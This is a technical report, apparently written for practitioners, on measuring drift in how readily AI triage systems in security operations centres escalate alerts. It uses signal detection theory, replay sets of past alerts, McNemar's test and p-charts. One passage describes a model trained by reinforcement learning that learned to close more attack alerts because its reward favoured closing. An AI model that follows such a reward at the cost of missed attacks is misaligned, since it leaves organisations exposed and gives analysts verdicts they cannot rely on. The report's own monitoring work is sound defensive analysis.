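# Detecting drift in how readily AI triage systems escalate security alerts

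## How AI triage works and what it means for it to become more aggressive

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks. Detection tools send the team an alert when some activity, such as a login or a running program, matches a suspicious pattern. Most alerts turn out to be harmless, so someone must first decide whether to escalate each one, which means sending it on for human investigation, or close it as needing none. Security teams call this decision triage. Analysts have long done triage by hand, and many SOCs now give part of the work to an AI system.

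After deployment, an AI triage system may begin to escalate alerts on weaker evidence, which makes it more aggressive, or require stronger evidence, which makes it more permissive. Drift is a lasting change in the system's decisions or in their quality, whether or not anyone planned it. An aggressive shift sends analysts more harmless alerts, while a permissive one leaves more attacks uninvestigated. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of either shift because harmless alerts outnumber threats so heavily that accuracy can rise while the system misses more attacks.

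### From detection tool to analyst

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) divides work on security alerts into upstream and downstream parts. Upstream, detection tools turn raw activity into alerts. Intrusion detection systems monitor network traffic, endpoint detection and response software monitors laptops and servers, and a security information and event management (SIEM) platform runs detection rules on logs from many sources. Downstream, people and software decide which alerts deserve attention. Triage is part of this downstream work and doesn't change the detection rules. In a typical security operations center (SOC), tier 1 analysts triage alerts, tier 2 analysts investigate those that tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 analysts do forensics and hunt for threats.

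Most of the work comes from detection tools. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), a survey by the training organisation SANS, 86% of respondents named endpoint alerts as a trigger for a SOC response, 78% named automated SIEM alerts and 77% named user reports.

Suppose a rule fires because one account has logged in from two distant cities within an hour. The cause may be a stolen password, or an employee whose traffic runs through a company network abroad. To find out which, somebody has to look up the account's login history, the device and perhaps the employee's travel plans. An AI triage system sits between the detection tool and the analyst. It takes in the alert, in some designs gathers more evidence, and returns a verdict. An analyst then sees the escalated alerts and usually discovers any that were escalated wrongly. Closed alerts may get no further review, so wrong closures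 often go unnoticed.

Real threats are rare among incoming alerts. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. Threat prevalence, the share of incoming alerts that need investigation, varies widely between organisations and types of alert.

### Explicit and implicit thresholds

The simpler kind of triage system is a machine-learning classifier. Engineers train it on past alerts, and it gives each new alert a score between 0 and 1. The system escalates every alert that scores at or above a set threshold, such as 0.5. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) describes one example, AACT (Automated Alert Classification and Triage), which learns to reproduce analysts' triage decisions and automatically closes clearly harmless alerts. Where a system has a numeric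 threshold, its owners can read, record and change it, and lowering it makes the system more aggressive.

A language-model agent consists of a large language model, written instructions (the prompt) and tools for looking things up. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment in which such an agent starts from a single alert. It can search the SIEM for related alerts, follow an IP address or user name through security records, count events and look for unusual spikes. It then decides whether to escalate or close the alert and writes a justification. The agent has a threshold for how much evidence is enough, but it is implicit in the combination of model, prompt and tools rather than set as a number.

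Each of those parts affects where the threshold lies. For the prompt, the clearest evidence comes from *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026), which used alerts from a large enterprise's SOC. The agent in the study follows a "skill", a text document with sections on principles, triage strategy, lessons from experience and edge cases. *REFINE* reports that when this document was revised automatically, a single edit often made the share of threats caught change abruptly. An engineer can expect a small effect from moving a classifier's threshold from 0.50 to 0.48, but not necessarily from rewriting one sentence of a prompt.

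The tools determine what evidence reaches the model. In one of the designs Tsegai and colleagues tested, the agent closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. This is a correlation, and attacks that leave few records may be harder to recognise. But an empty search is weak evidence that an alert is harmless, and the agent's verdicts closely tracked whether its searches came back empty.

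Many products mix both kinds of threshold. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of cooperating agents that first routes an alert to one or more specialised workflows. Some of these contain numeric rules, such as a check for two logins more than 500 miles apart in too short a time to travel between them. A final agent combines the results and escalates the alert if any workflow does. That rule also affects how aggressive the system is. If three workflows each wrongly escalated 1% of harmless alerts, independently of one another, together they would wrongly escalate almost 3%.

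### Ability to discriminate and readiness to escalate

A triage system that escalates more may have become better at recognising threats, or merely readier to escalate anything. Signal detection theory, a framework from the study of perception, separates the two. *Beyond detection rate* explains in its primer that the theory places every case on a single scale of evidence, where harmless alerts form one bell curve and threats form another, higher up. The system escalates every case above a certain point, called the criterion. Because the curves overlap, it escalates some harmless alerts and misses some threats.

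Two rates are enough to estimate both properties. The miss rate is the share of real threats that the system closes, and the false escalation rate is the share of harmless alerts that it escalates. In the form that Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give for any decision on whether to act, and with triage terms put in, the formulas are:

d′ = z(1 − miss rate) − z(false escalation rate)

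c = −½ × [z(1 − miss rate) + z(false escalation rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.95) is about 1.64 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. The distance between the two bell curves, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), measures how well the system tells threats from harmless alerts. The position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the curves is c, which is negative when the system is inclined to escalate and positive when it is reluctant to, so c falls when the system becomes more aggressive.

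The word "conservative" can be confusing here because Dong and colleagues use it for a positive c, a reluctance to act, while Wei and colleagues use it for the opposite tendency, their rule of escalating whenever any workflow does.

Language models can differ in how readily they act even when they are about equally accurate. Dong and colleagues compared two models on a benchmark for judging when a situation calls for a tool. Their balanced accuracies (the average of the accuracy on each kind of case) were nearly identical, at 0.65 and 0.64. Yet one model rarely called the tool even when it should have, and the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. On the group's own test, two releases of the same size in the Mistral-Small-24B family fell on opposite sides of neutral. So a SOC's escalations could change markedly when it replaces a model with a successor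 of the same size, although none of these tests involved security alerts.

The criterion can depend on the prompt as well as the model. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and varied the one prompt sentence that stated what share were AI texts. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved the criterion (c) by 1.19 on average and sensitivity (d′) by only 0.14.

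Both formulas assume that the two bell curves have the same width. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this on three language models answering factual questions and found clearly unequal widths in all of them. Unequal widths can make d′ change even when a system's ability does not. Suppose a system misses 5% of threats and escalates 5% of harmless alerts, and the curve for threats is about 1.7 times as wide as the curve for harmless alerts. If only the system's criterion moves, until it escalates 1% of harmless alerts, the simple formula gives a rise in d′ from 3.29 to about 3.56. Small changes in d′ are therefore weak evidence of a change in ability.

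### The escalation rate and a worked example

The figure that a SOC can read off most easily is the escalation rate, the share of all alerts in a period that the system escalates. It depends on three quantities:

escalation rate = prevalence × (1 − miss rate) + (1 − prevalence) × false escalation rate

The first term covers the threats that the system escalates, and the second covers the harmless alerts it escalates. The equation holds for every triage system because it only adds these two groups together.

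A hypothetical SOC receives 10,000 alerts a week, of which 100 are threats. At baseline, its system catches 95 of the threats and escalates 5% of the 9,900 harmless alerts. The table compares this baseline with an aggressive shift and a permissive shift, both at nearly the same d′, and with a week in which an attack wave raises prevalence to 4% but the system does not change.

| State | Threats caught | Harmless alerts escalated | All escalations | Escalation rate | Accuracy | d′ | c |
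|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 95 of 100 | 495 (5%) | 590 | 5.9% | 95.0% | 3.29 | 0.00 |
| Aggressive shift | 97 of 100 | 792 (8%) | 889 | 8.9% | 92.1% | 3.29 | −0.24 |
| Permissive shift | 83 of 100 | 99 (1%) | 182 | 1.8% | 98.8% | 3.28 | +0.69 |
| Attack wave | 380 of 400 | 480 (5%) | 860 | 8.6% | 95.0% | 3.29 | 0.00 |

The permissive shift has the highest accuracy in the table, but it misses 17 threats a week, compared with 5 for the baseline. A system that closed every alert would have even higher accuracy, 99%, but would catch no threats.

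The attack wave raises the escalation rate almost as much as the aggressive shift does, even though the system has not changed. A control chart, which plots a rate against the limits of its normal variation, could flag both weeks without distinguishing between them. Such swings in prevalence are realistic. Chen and colleagues sampled alerts of the same types from an earlier and a later period. The share of threats fell from 9% to about 3% among alerts about attackers' remote-control traffic and rose from 8% to about 13% among alerts about the theft of password hashes. The samples held only 100 and 150 alerts, so part of the difference may be due to chance.

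The escalation rate is also a poor measure of missed threats, because 495 of the 590 baseline escalations concern harmless alerts. If the system missed every threat but still escalated the same harmless alerts, the rate would fall only from 5.9% to 4.95%. At the prevalence of 0.01% that Ndichu and colleagues cite, the same SOC would receive one threat a week, and the escalation rate would almost exactly equal the false escalation rate.

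Real systems often differ in both ability and readiness. Tsegai and colleagues ran five agent designs, all using the same underlying model, on 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario, 18% of them attack-related. The designs escalated between 8.5% and 14.0% of alerts and missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attacks. The design that escalated the fewest alerts missed 54.2%. The group then built AIDA, in which separate agents propose, challenge and judge each verdict. AIDA requires stronger evidence to close an alert. It escalated 18.4% of alerts and missed 3.1% of attacks. The published rates imply a d′ of roughly 3.3 and a c of 1.4 for the best of the five designs, against 4.1 and 0.2 for AIDA. AIDA was thus better at distinguishing attacks from harmless activity and also much readier to escalate. The figures for the earlier design are rough because they rest on a single false escalation.

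### What the two errors cost

A false escalation costs an analyst's time. A missed threat may leave an intruder at work inside the network. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, turn this difference into a threshold. Let p be the probability that an alert is a threat. Closing it carries an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss, and escalating it carries an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false escalation. Escalation is the cheaper choice once p reaches

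t* = cost of a false escalation ÷ (cost of a false escalation + cost of a miss)

If a miss is weighted ten times as heavily as a false escalation, t* is 1/11, or about 0.09, far below the customary 0.5. Chowdhury and Tanvir compared thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.09 in a simulation on a public set of network traffic. The 0.7 threshold increased missed attacks, and the 0.09 threshold cut the weighted total of errors by orders of magnitude. But the ten-to-one ratio was their assumption, and no analysts took part. Setting the threshold this way also requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 9% of alerts with a score of 0.09 are threats. If calibration worsens, the same threshold no longer corresponds to the same probability of a threat.

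In the worked example, which state is best depends on how heavily a miss is weighted relative to a false escalation. If a miss counts ten times as much, the weighted weekly total of errors is 545 for the baseline, 822 for the aggressive state and 269 for the permissive state, so the permissive shift would be an improvement. The baseline has the lowest total when a miss counts between 33 and about 149 times as much, and the aggressive state has the lowest above that. A SOC that hasn't chosen a ratio can detect that its system has shifted but can't tell whether the shift made it worse. Chen and colleagues avoid choosing a ratio by accepting a new version of their triage document only if it catches every threat in a set of past alerts, then picking the most accurate of the versions that pass. On later alerts, the chosen versions still caught every threat in three of four alert types and about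 81% in the fourth.

How strong the evidence must be to justify escalation also depends on the prevalence of threats. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a similar model for human memory, in which the best criterion depends on how common the targets are as well as on costs and benefits. At 1% prevalence, the odds that an alert is a threat start at 1 to 99. A threshold of 1/11 means odds of 1 to 10, so the evidence has to multiply the starting odds by about 10. In the attack wave, the odds start at 1 to 24 and a factor of 2.4 is enough. A system that accounts for the wave should therefore become more aggressive while it lasts. Language models may adjust too much. In Laubrock's experiment, the fully trained versions of five out of six models reacted to the stated prevalence 1.3 to 3.9 times as strongly as an ideal observer would, though the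 size of the effect varied with the wording.

### How widely SOCs use AI triage

AI is now common in SOCs, but the surveys do not separate triage well from other uses. Crowley found that 79% of 444 respondents used AI or machine-learning tools and that 36% had made them part of a defined workflow. In a separate SANS survey of 536 practitioners (SANS, 2026), 78% actively used AI in their security strategy, up from 50% a year earlier. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 27% of those users called their deployment mature, and that 37% of all respondents were confident in AI decisions on alert triage and prioritisation without human involvement.

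*Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 39% of Dropzone AI's respondents used AI for autonomous investigations, a use closer to triage. Dropzone AI sells AI for SOCs, so it has an interest in the result. None of these figures shows how many SOCs let an AI system close alerts on its own.

Few teams measure the metrics that would reveal a shift in either direction. Bromiley found that 45% of organisations judged their AI by time and cost savings. Only 25% tracked the share of real threats it caught, and 17% tracked its false positive rate.

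## What changes the system's decisions, and how replaying fixed alerts reveals it

An AI triage system's decisions can change because someone altered the system, such as its model or prompt, or because the alerts and attacks reaching it have changed. The remedies differ, since an engineer can undo a prompt edit but not a new attack technique. Replaying a fixed collection of past alerts, called a replay set, helps distinguish these causes. The alerts and their evidence stay the same, so if the verdicts change by more than they normally vary between runs, the cause is in the system.

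| Cause | Usual effect on escalation | Visible in a replay? |
|---|---|---|
| *Inside the system* | | |
| New model version | Either way, depending on the model and the task | Yes |
| New prompt or workflow | Either way, sometimes abruptly | Yes |
| Missing data or a failed tool | Usually towards closing | Only if the replay uses the live tools |
| Retraining | Towards whatever the training rewards | Yes |
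| Memory of past cases | Depends on the stored cases | Only if the replay includes the current memory |
| *Outside the system* | | |
| New detection rules | More alerts; the escalation rate falls if most are harmless | No |
| New mix of alerts | Towards the rate of the types that have become more common | No |
| New attacker behaviour | Often towards closing | Not until the set contains examples |
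| New analyst standards | None until they enter training data, prompts or memory | No |

### New model versions

When a SOC calls a hosted language model through the provider's API, the model name in the call may identify one fixed version, called a snapshot, or it may be an alias that the provider redirects to newer versions over time. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, checked nine providers. All nine offered dated or versioned names, but only five documented a snapshot that customers could pin, and only two published a list of the snapshots behind their aliases. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat kept its name for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A provider can also change its system prompt, safety filters or routing without changing the model. Setting the temperature, which controls random variation in the output, to 0 doesn't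 prevent any of these changes.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recounts that in March 2023 developers noticed GPT-4 following instructions differently, although OpenAI had announced no update and no monitoring alarm had gone off. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) traces research on such changes back to 2022, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou found significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning APIs they tested. The same three researchers compared versions of ChatGPT in 2023, but that comparison isn't evidence of silent change because the versions were openly different.

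To look for unannounced changes, Chauvin's group sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one provider) every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the first piece of text in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 0.86 per endpoint per year, and none on the 19 endpoints run by OpenAI. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software, and no provider confirmed a particular change. The results suggest that the risk depends heavily on the provider.

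Tests on security alerts show more clearly how much a new model can change triage decisions. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026), a study from the security company CrowdStrike, tested five general-purpose models on the same 1,000 alerts from Windows computers. Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised 31.4% of the threats and wrongly flagged 8.7% of the harmless alerts. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B recognised 67.2% and wrongly flagged 36.3%. By the formulas in the previous section, the two were about equally able to tell threats from harmless alerts (d′ of roughly 0.9 and 0.8), but their criteria differed widely (c of 0.92 and −0.05). If each "malicious" verdict counts as an escalation, replacing Nemotron with Haiku would have cut the escalation rate on these alerts from about 55% to 23%.

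All three Claude models in that test leaned towards "benign". In *Prompting the Priorities* (2025), however, every model tested tended to set the priority too high on a related task, ranking software vulnerabilities by urgency. A SOC therefore can't predict from a model's general reputation for caution whether switching to it will raise or lower escalations, and has to test the model on the SOC's own alerts.

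### New prompts and workflows

Changing a system's design can matter as much as changing its model. Tsegai and colleagues isolated the effect of design in their test environment, ALERT-BENCH, by using the same model (GPT-4.1), search tools and alerts for every design in their main comparison. The miss rate was 3.1% for AIDA and at least 40.4% for each of the five earlier designs.

Two of the earlier designs made the agent review its own verdict, and the reviews shifted decisions in opposite directions. In Self-Refine, the agent criticises and revises its first answer, which turned 73 closures into escalations and raised false escalations from 8 to 65. In Chain-of-Verification, the agent writes and answers checking questions, which turned 79 escalations into closures and cut the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67 out of 225. Adding a "check your answer" step could thus make a system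 escalate more or fewer alerts, and in both designs the step introduced more errors than it corrected.

In AIDA, by contrast, one agent challenges a proposed verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, and another acts as judge and can ask for another round of searches. The judge may close an alert only if the evidence gives a harmless explanation or the investigation is complete enough to justify closing. AIDA made an average of 4.79 tool calls before closing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one, while the earlier designs made about the same number before closing as before escalating.

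Nearly all the attack alerts in this test, 220 of 225, came from two kinds of website scanning, and the group had adjusted AIDA's instructions using other alerts from the same recording. In a second scenario with more varied attacks, AIDA still caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. However, the share it caught depended on the model, ranging from 9% to 100% across five openly available models on a subset of 300 alerts. Gemma 4 31B caught all 54 attack alerts but wrongly escalated about 31 harmless ones, while GPT-OSS 120B caught 33 and wrongly escalated about 5.

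*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) measured the same trade-off in a simulated company with 26 types of attack. Language models triaged alerts that an earlier stage had filtered. In 59 of the scored alerts, the model's input included part of an attack. Without a model, analysts would have received 32.7 false alarms a day.

| Triage design | False alarms per day | Attack alerts closed | Detected attacks left with no alert |
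|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 of 59 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite with a closing rule | 7.3 | 17 of 59 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 of 59 | 12 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 as an agent with search tools | 9.3 | 18 of 46 | 9 of 39 |

Both models closed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed between a third and a half of the alerts that showed an attack. The closing rule in the second row let the model close an alert only if its output confidence was at least 0.9 and the earlier stage had given the alert a risk score below 0.9. With the same model and alerts, the rule nearly halved the number of attack alerts closed and almost tripled the number of false alarms left open. These figures come from one simulated two-day period in which attacks were far more common than in a real SOC, so they are better evidence that a rule can shift the balance between the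 two errors than of how large the shift would be elsewhere.

### Missing data, memory and retraining

A failed tool or missing log source usually makes an agent more permissive. The previous section described how often agents close attack alerts after empty searches, and they close more as empty results accumulate. One of the designs Tsegai and colleagues tested escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when no search came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty searches. Its verdicts on harmless alerts barely depended on whether the searches found anything. An outage in a log source could therefore make a system miss many threats while barely changing its overall escalation rate. In Canale's simulation, flash-lite passed on 30% of attacks when it had the tables that link accounts to people and devices and 21% when it didn't, with no change in false alarms. A system that must find a harmless explanation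 before closing an alert, as AIDA must, might react to the same outage by escalating more.

Memory adds records of earlier cases to what the model reads. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) tested models that checked worked solutions for errors after reading a record of an earlier audit and repair. The criterion moved towards flagging less in all 15 combinations of model and wording, with no detectable gain in the models' ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Security alerts may behave differently, but a SOC whose triage system's memory fills up with harmless cases has reason to watch for a shift towards escalating less, even if the model and prompt haven't changed.

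Further training can make a system more or less likely to escalate alerts. Canale trained a small model on labelled alerts but left out ten attack types. After one pass through the data, the model closed 11% of alerts for familiar attack types and 36% for unfamiliar ones. A second pass lowered these rates to 2% and 13%, while the model still closed 89% of false alarms. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards, was also applied after the first pass. Across six runs, it raised the rates to 14–34% for familiar attack types and 43–86% for unfamiliar ones.

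The reward scheme may be the explanation. For its verdict, the model earned 1 point for closing a harmless alert and 0 for sending it to review. It lost 1 point for closing an attack alert and earned 0.5 for sending one to review. If p is the probability that an alert shows an attack, closing earns 1 − 2p on average and review earns 0.5p, so closing earns more whenever p is below 0.4. A SOC that weights a miss ten times as heavily as a false escalation should close an alert only when p is below about 0.09. Canale presents this explanation as a hypothesis, and making the penalty for closing attack alerts five times as large gave mixed results.

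### When the confidence score changes its meaning

Some systems close an alert automatically only if a confidence score is high enough. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* describes triage models that produce such a score. If a model answers with only a label, the probability it gives to the word "benign" can serve as the score. Khanna and colleagues found that this stops working when the model reasons in writing first. The reasoning already states the conclusion, so the model gives the label a probability near 1 whether it is right or wrong. If a SOC switched on reasoning and kept its old threshold, the system could automatically close almost every alert it labels "benign".

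The group's solution was a second model, called a calibrator, which uses the alert, the reasoning and the verdict to estimate the probability that the verdict is correct. At the strictest setting, the full system closed 64.8% of harmless alerts, compared with 21.8% for a model trained to give only a label. The calibrator needed its own training because an untrained model in the same role scored nearly every verdict at about 0.73, which left no usable threshold for closing alerts with high confidence. Canale's retrained models had a similar flaw. They gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so a rule requiring 0.9 never stopped them from closing an alert.

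Even the trained calibrator's scores fell into two clusters, one very high and one very low. Moving a threshold within the gap between them changes no verdicts, but moving it into a cluster can change many at once. An unchanged threshold is therefore weak evidence that a system is as aggressive as before.

### Causes outside the system

The CrowdStrike study also shows how performance can fall while the system stays the same. The group used two weeks of alerts to set the threshold for automatic closing so that 98.0% of closures were correct. In the following week, only 90.8% were correct. Part of the drop may be due to selection, because the group had also used the first two weeks to choose the model version. The accuracy of closures fell much less for a simpler system that gave only labels, from 98.9% to 98.3%, though it closed far fewer alerts.

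New attack techniques tend to make a trained system more permissive, as the gap between 11% and 36% in Canale's experiment suggests. A new detection rule can bring in alerts the system has never seen, and if most are harmless, the escalation rate falls even as the number of escalations rises. The mix of alerts matters because systems treat some types differently from others. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent at Amazon Web Services that wrongly flagged 17% of harmless misconfiguration alerts but 52% of harmless alerts about malicious files.

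When analysts change their standards, the system's verdicts stay the same until the new standard reaches it through training data, prompts or memory. If analysts begin to treat a certain kind of login as harmless, for example, the system keeps escalating it until then and appears to have become too aggressive.

### Choosing the alerts for a replay set

Threats are too rare for a simple random sample to measure the miss rate precisely. At a prevalence of 1%, a sample of 1,000 alerts would contain about ten threats, and one changed verdict on a threat would move the miss rate by about ten percentage points. A replay set should therefore contain a much larger proportion of threats than live traffic. The SOC should report the miss rate and the false escalation rate separately, because the overall escalation rate on such a set is a poor guide to the live rate.

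Tsegai and colleagues sampled attack alerts by phase of the attack and harmless alerts by detection rule, with a fixed random seed so that others could draw the same sample. A SOC can do the same with its own alert types. It should also include alerts on which the system's verdict varies between runs, since those are likely to change first when the criterion moves. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) applies this idea to hosted models by finding prompts on which a model is close to switching between two outputs, then checking whether its outputs for those prompts change. This made the method about 30 times cheaper than the next best one that uses only a model's output.

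A SOC with few past threats to replay can simulate more. Begimher and colleagues started with 129 patterns from real incidents and re-enacted them, with variations, in test cloud accounts to produce 794 cases. One security engineer labelled each case and another reviewed it. They disagreed on about 8% of cases and settled these by discussion. A SOC needs labels to judge whether changed verdicts are improvements, though it can count the changes without them.

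### Freezing the evidence

Storing the alert is enough to replay a classifier that reads only the alert. An agent also searches logs, which may have expired or gained new entries by the time of the replay. The simplest remedy is to save the search results from the original investigation. However, a new version of the agent may run searches that have no saved results, and getting nothing back could make it appear to escalate less readily than it does.

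A searchable copy of the logs avoids this. Tsegai and colleagues loaded recorded logs into a SIEM in their original order, kept the original timestamps and gave every agent the same search functions. The agents could not access the correct labels. A SOC should likewise leave out case notes written after the original decision. It should also save the other sources the agent consults, such as device inventories, reputation lists for internet addresses and the contents of its memory.

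The copy also has to include the log sources that the live system uses, or the replay would test the system with less information than it has in service. The cases in SIR-Bench contained only CloudTrail logs, which record actions in an Amazon cloud account but not the programs running on a machine. On malicious-file cases, the agent found 18% of the facts that required investigation beyond the alert.

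### Repeating the runs

Language models can give different answers to the same input even at temperature 0. Chauvin and colleagues explain that providers process requests in batches, where the other requests can slightly alter the calculation, and may send successive requests to different hardware. Flash-lite still repeated all 169 of its verdicts exactly in one of Canale's tests, while Gemini 4 didn't always give the same answer twice.

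Begimher and colleagues ran their triage agent ten times over two weeks and found standard deviations of 1 to 3 percentage points across their measures. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between one run before a change and one run after it has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so a difference of less than about 8 points could easily be noise. Averaging five runs before the change and five after it reduces that margin to about 4 points. Replay sets smaller than theirs will usually give noisier results.

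Individual verdicts can be much less stable than averages. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) tested scanners that look for malicious add-ons for AI agents. Over three runs, the F1 score (a combination of the share of malicious items caught and the share of flags that are correct) had a standard deviation below 0.02 in most settings. Yet on one dataset, two scanners changed their verdicts on 57% and 64% of items. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) found more stable verdicts in a system that looks for software vulnerabilities, where 93.1% of candidates received the same verdict in all ten runs. *MARS* (2026), a study of malware analysis, found that verdicts were less consistent for malicious files than for harmless ones in 17 of 18 combinations of model, platform and method. If alert triage behaves similarly, the miss rate will be harder to measure than the false-alarm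 rate.

A SOC should therefore replay the set several times before any change, to learn how much its own system's decisions vary, and the same number of times afterwards. AIDA cost about $0.11 per alert with GPT-4.1, so five runs on 400 alerts would cost only about $220.

### Counting changed verdicts in each direction

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language-model systems safely, defines behavioural drift between two versions as the share of requests that have a different outcome:

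D = share of cases x for which g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)

Here g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the outcomes that the old and new versions choose for case x. For triage, it helps to divide D by direction and by the true label. Suppose a SOC replays 100 threats and 300 harmless alerts, takes the majority verdict of five runs for each version, and finds these changes:

| True label | Closed before, escalated now | Escalated before, closed now |
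|---|---|---|
| Threat (100 alerts) | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless (300 alerts) | 19 | 5 |

In total, 30 of 400 verdicts changed, so D is 7.5%. Threats and harmless alerts both moved mainly towards escalation, as expected when a system becomes more aggressive. If the system had become better at recognising threats, threats would have moved mainly towards escalation and harmless alerts mainly towards closure.

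McNemar's test, which Tsegai and colleagues used to compare their designs, shows whether such an imbalance could be due to chance. It uses only the alerts whose verdict changed, and calculates how likely their split would be if changes in each direction were equally probable. For the harmless alerts, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 19 to 5 is about 0.7%. For the threats, the probability of one at least as uneven as 5 to 1 is about 22%, so the apparent fall in missed threats may be due to chance. The test treats alerts as independent, so a SOC should avoid including many from the same incident.

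Comparing only totals would miss some of these changes. When Tsegai and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with Qwen3.5 9B in AIDA, the count of each kind of correct and incorrect verdict stayed the same, although the two models disagreed on two alerts.

Because providers can change a model without notice, a SOC should replay the set on a schedule as well as before its own releases. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) argues that customers need their own tests because a provider can't anticipate every application's requirements. Between replays, a SOC can run a cheap check like the one-letter prompt and replay the full set when it detects a change. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Their method works only with APIs that return probabilities, and 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the model marketplace OpenRouter returned them.

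### Refreshing the set

As a replay set ages, it becomes less like the system's current alerts. Replacing the whole set would break the comparison with earlier results, so *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one. A SOC can keep a permanent core, add a block of recent alerts every quarter, and report results for the core and each block separately.

When a team replaces a block of fixed alerts, it should run the same version of the system on the old and new blocks. If the false escalation rate is 5% on the old block and 8% on the new one, the 3-point difference comes from the alerts (or from noise), since the system is the same. The team can then compare later results on the new block with 8% instead of 5%.

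The set also becomes less useful if engineers use it to improve the system. A prompt revised until it handles 400 alerts correctly may do worse on others, as the drop to 81% on one alert type in the *REFINE* study suggests. Tsegai and colleagues kept 170 alerts for development and left them out of all their reported results. A SOC should likewise keep its replay alerts separate from those it uses for development, and out of the system's training data and memory.

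### What a replay cannot show

Replaying fixed alerts can't reveal a change that exists only in live traffic. If CrowdStrike's researchers had kept replaying the alerts from their first two weeks, they would still have found about 98% of closures correct, even as the figure for new alerts fell to 90.8%. A replay also can't show how the system handles new detection rules or unfamiliar attacks until examples of them are added to the replayed set.

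Stored evidence can also hide a failure in the live system. If a log source stops sending data, the replay still uses the old records in its own copy. Counting how often live searches fail or return nothing would help catch this, as would running a few replay alerts through the live connections if the original logs still exist. A replay may also miss timeouts that happen only when the live system is busy.

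A replay is also likely to understate the miss rate, because past threats are labelled as threats only if someone recognised them. Attacks that both the system and the analysts missed are likely to be absent from the set or labelled harmless. A change in the miss rate between two versions may still be informative. *RADE* also notes that counting outcomes can't detect a change in the content of an answer if the outcome stays the same. A triage system could escalate the same alerts as before but give analysts worse explanations, and the count of changed verdicts would still be zero.

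## Tracking the escalation rate over time

A replay shows whether the system has changed, but only on stored alerts and only when someone runs it. The escalation rate comes from live traffic, and a SOC can calculate it every day from the system's log without having analysts judge any alerts. A lasting change in the rate means that the system or the alerts it receives have changed, but it doesn't show which, or whether the new decisions are right.

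The charts described here come from industrial quality control. The experiments on their limits used data from content moderation, finance, surveys and simulated streams, but no security alerts. The SOC figures are calculations from the worked example, not measurements.

### Limits for ordinary variation

A p-chart plots a proportion, such as the weekly escalation rate, against limits that ordinary variation should rarely cross. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the limits as:

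p̄ ± 3 × √(p̄ × (1 − p̄) ÷ n)

Here p̄ is the baseline escalation rate and n is the number of alerts in the week. The statistics guide *P Chart* notes that p̄ is a weighted average if weekly volumes differ. It equals all escalations in the baseline period divided by all alerts in that period. The square root is the standard deviation that the weekly rate would have if the system escalated each alert independently with probability p̄.

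In the worked example, the baseline rate is 5.9% and the SOC receives 10,000 alerts a week. The standard deviation is √(0.059 × 0.941 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.24 percentage points, so the limits are about 5.2% and 6.6%. If nothing changes, about one week in 370 should fall outside them. The aggressive shift (8.9%), the permissive shift (1.8%) and the attack wave (8.6%) all fall far outside.

The limits are wider when there are fewer alerts. For a single day with about 1,430 alerts, they are 4.0% and 7.8%. For one customer with 200 alerts a week, they are 0.9% and 10.9%, so that customer's rate could almost double without crossing the upper limit.

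### Why real limits must be wider

The formula assumes that alerts are independent, but they often arrive in bursts. One intrusion can trigger the same rule on fifty machines, and a badly written rule can fire hundreds of times in an afternoon. If such a rule produced 300 extra alerts in a normal week and the system escalated them all, the rate would rise to 890 out of 10,300, or 8.6%, even though the system was no readier to escalate than before.

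Even small, regular bursts of alerts can increase the standard deviation of the escalation rate. If alerts always came in groups of four and the system gave every alert in a group the same verdict, 10,000 alerts would carry only as much information as 2,500 independent ones, so the standard deviation would be twice what the formula gives.

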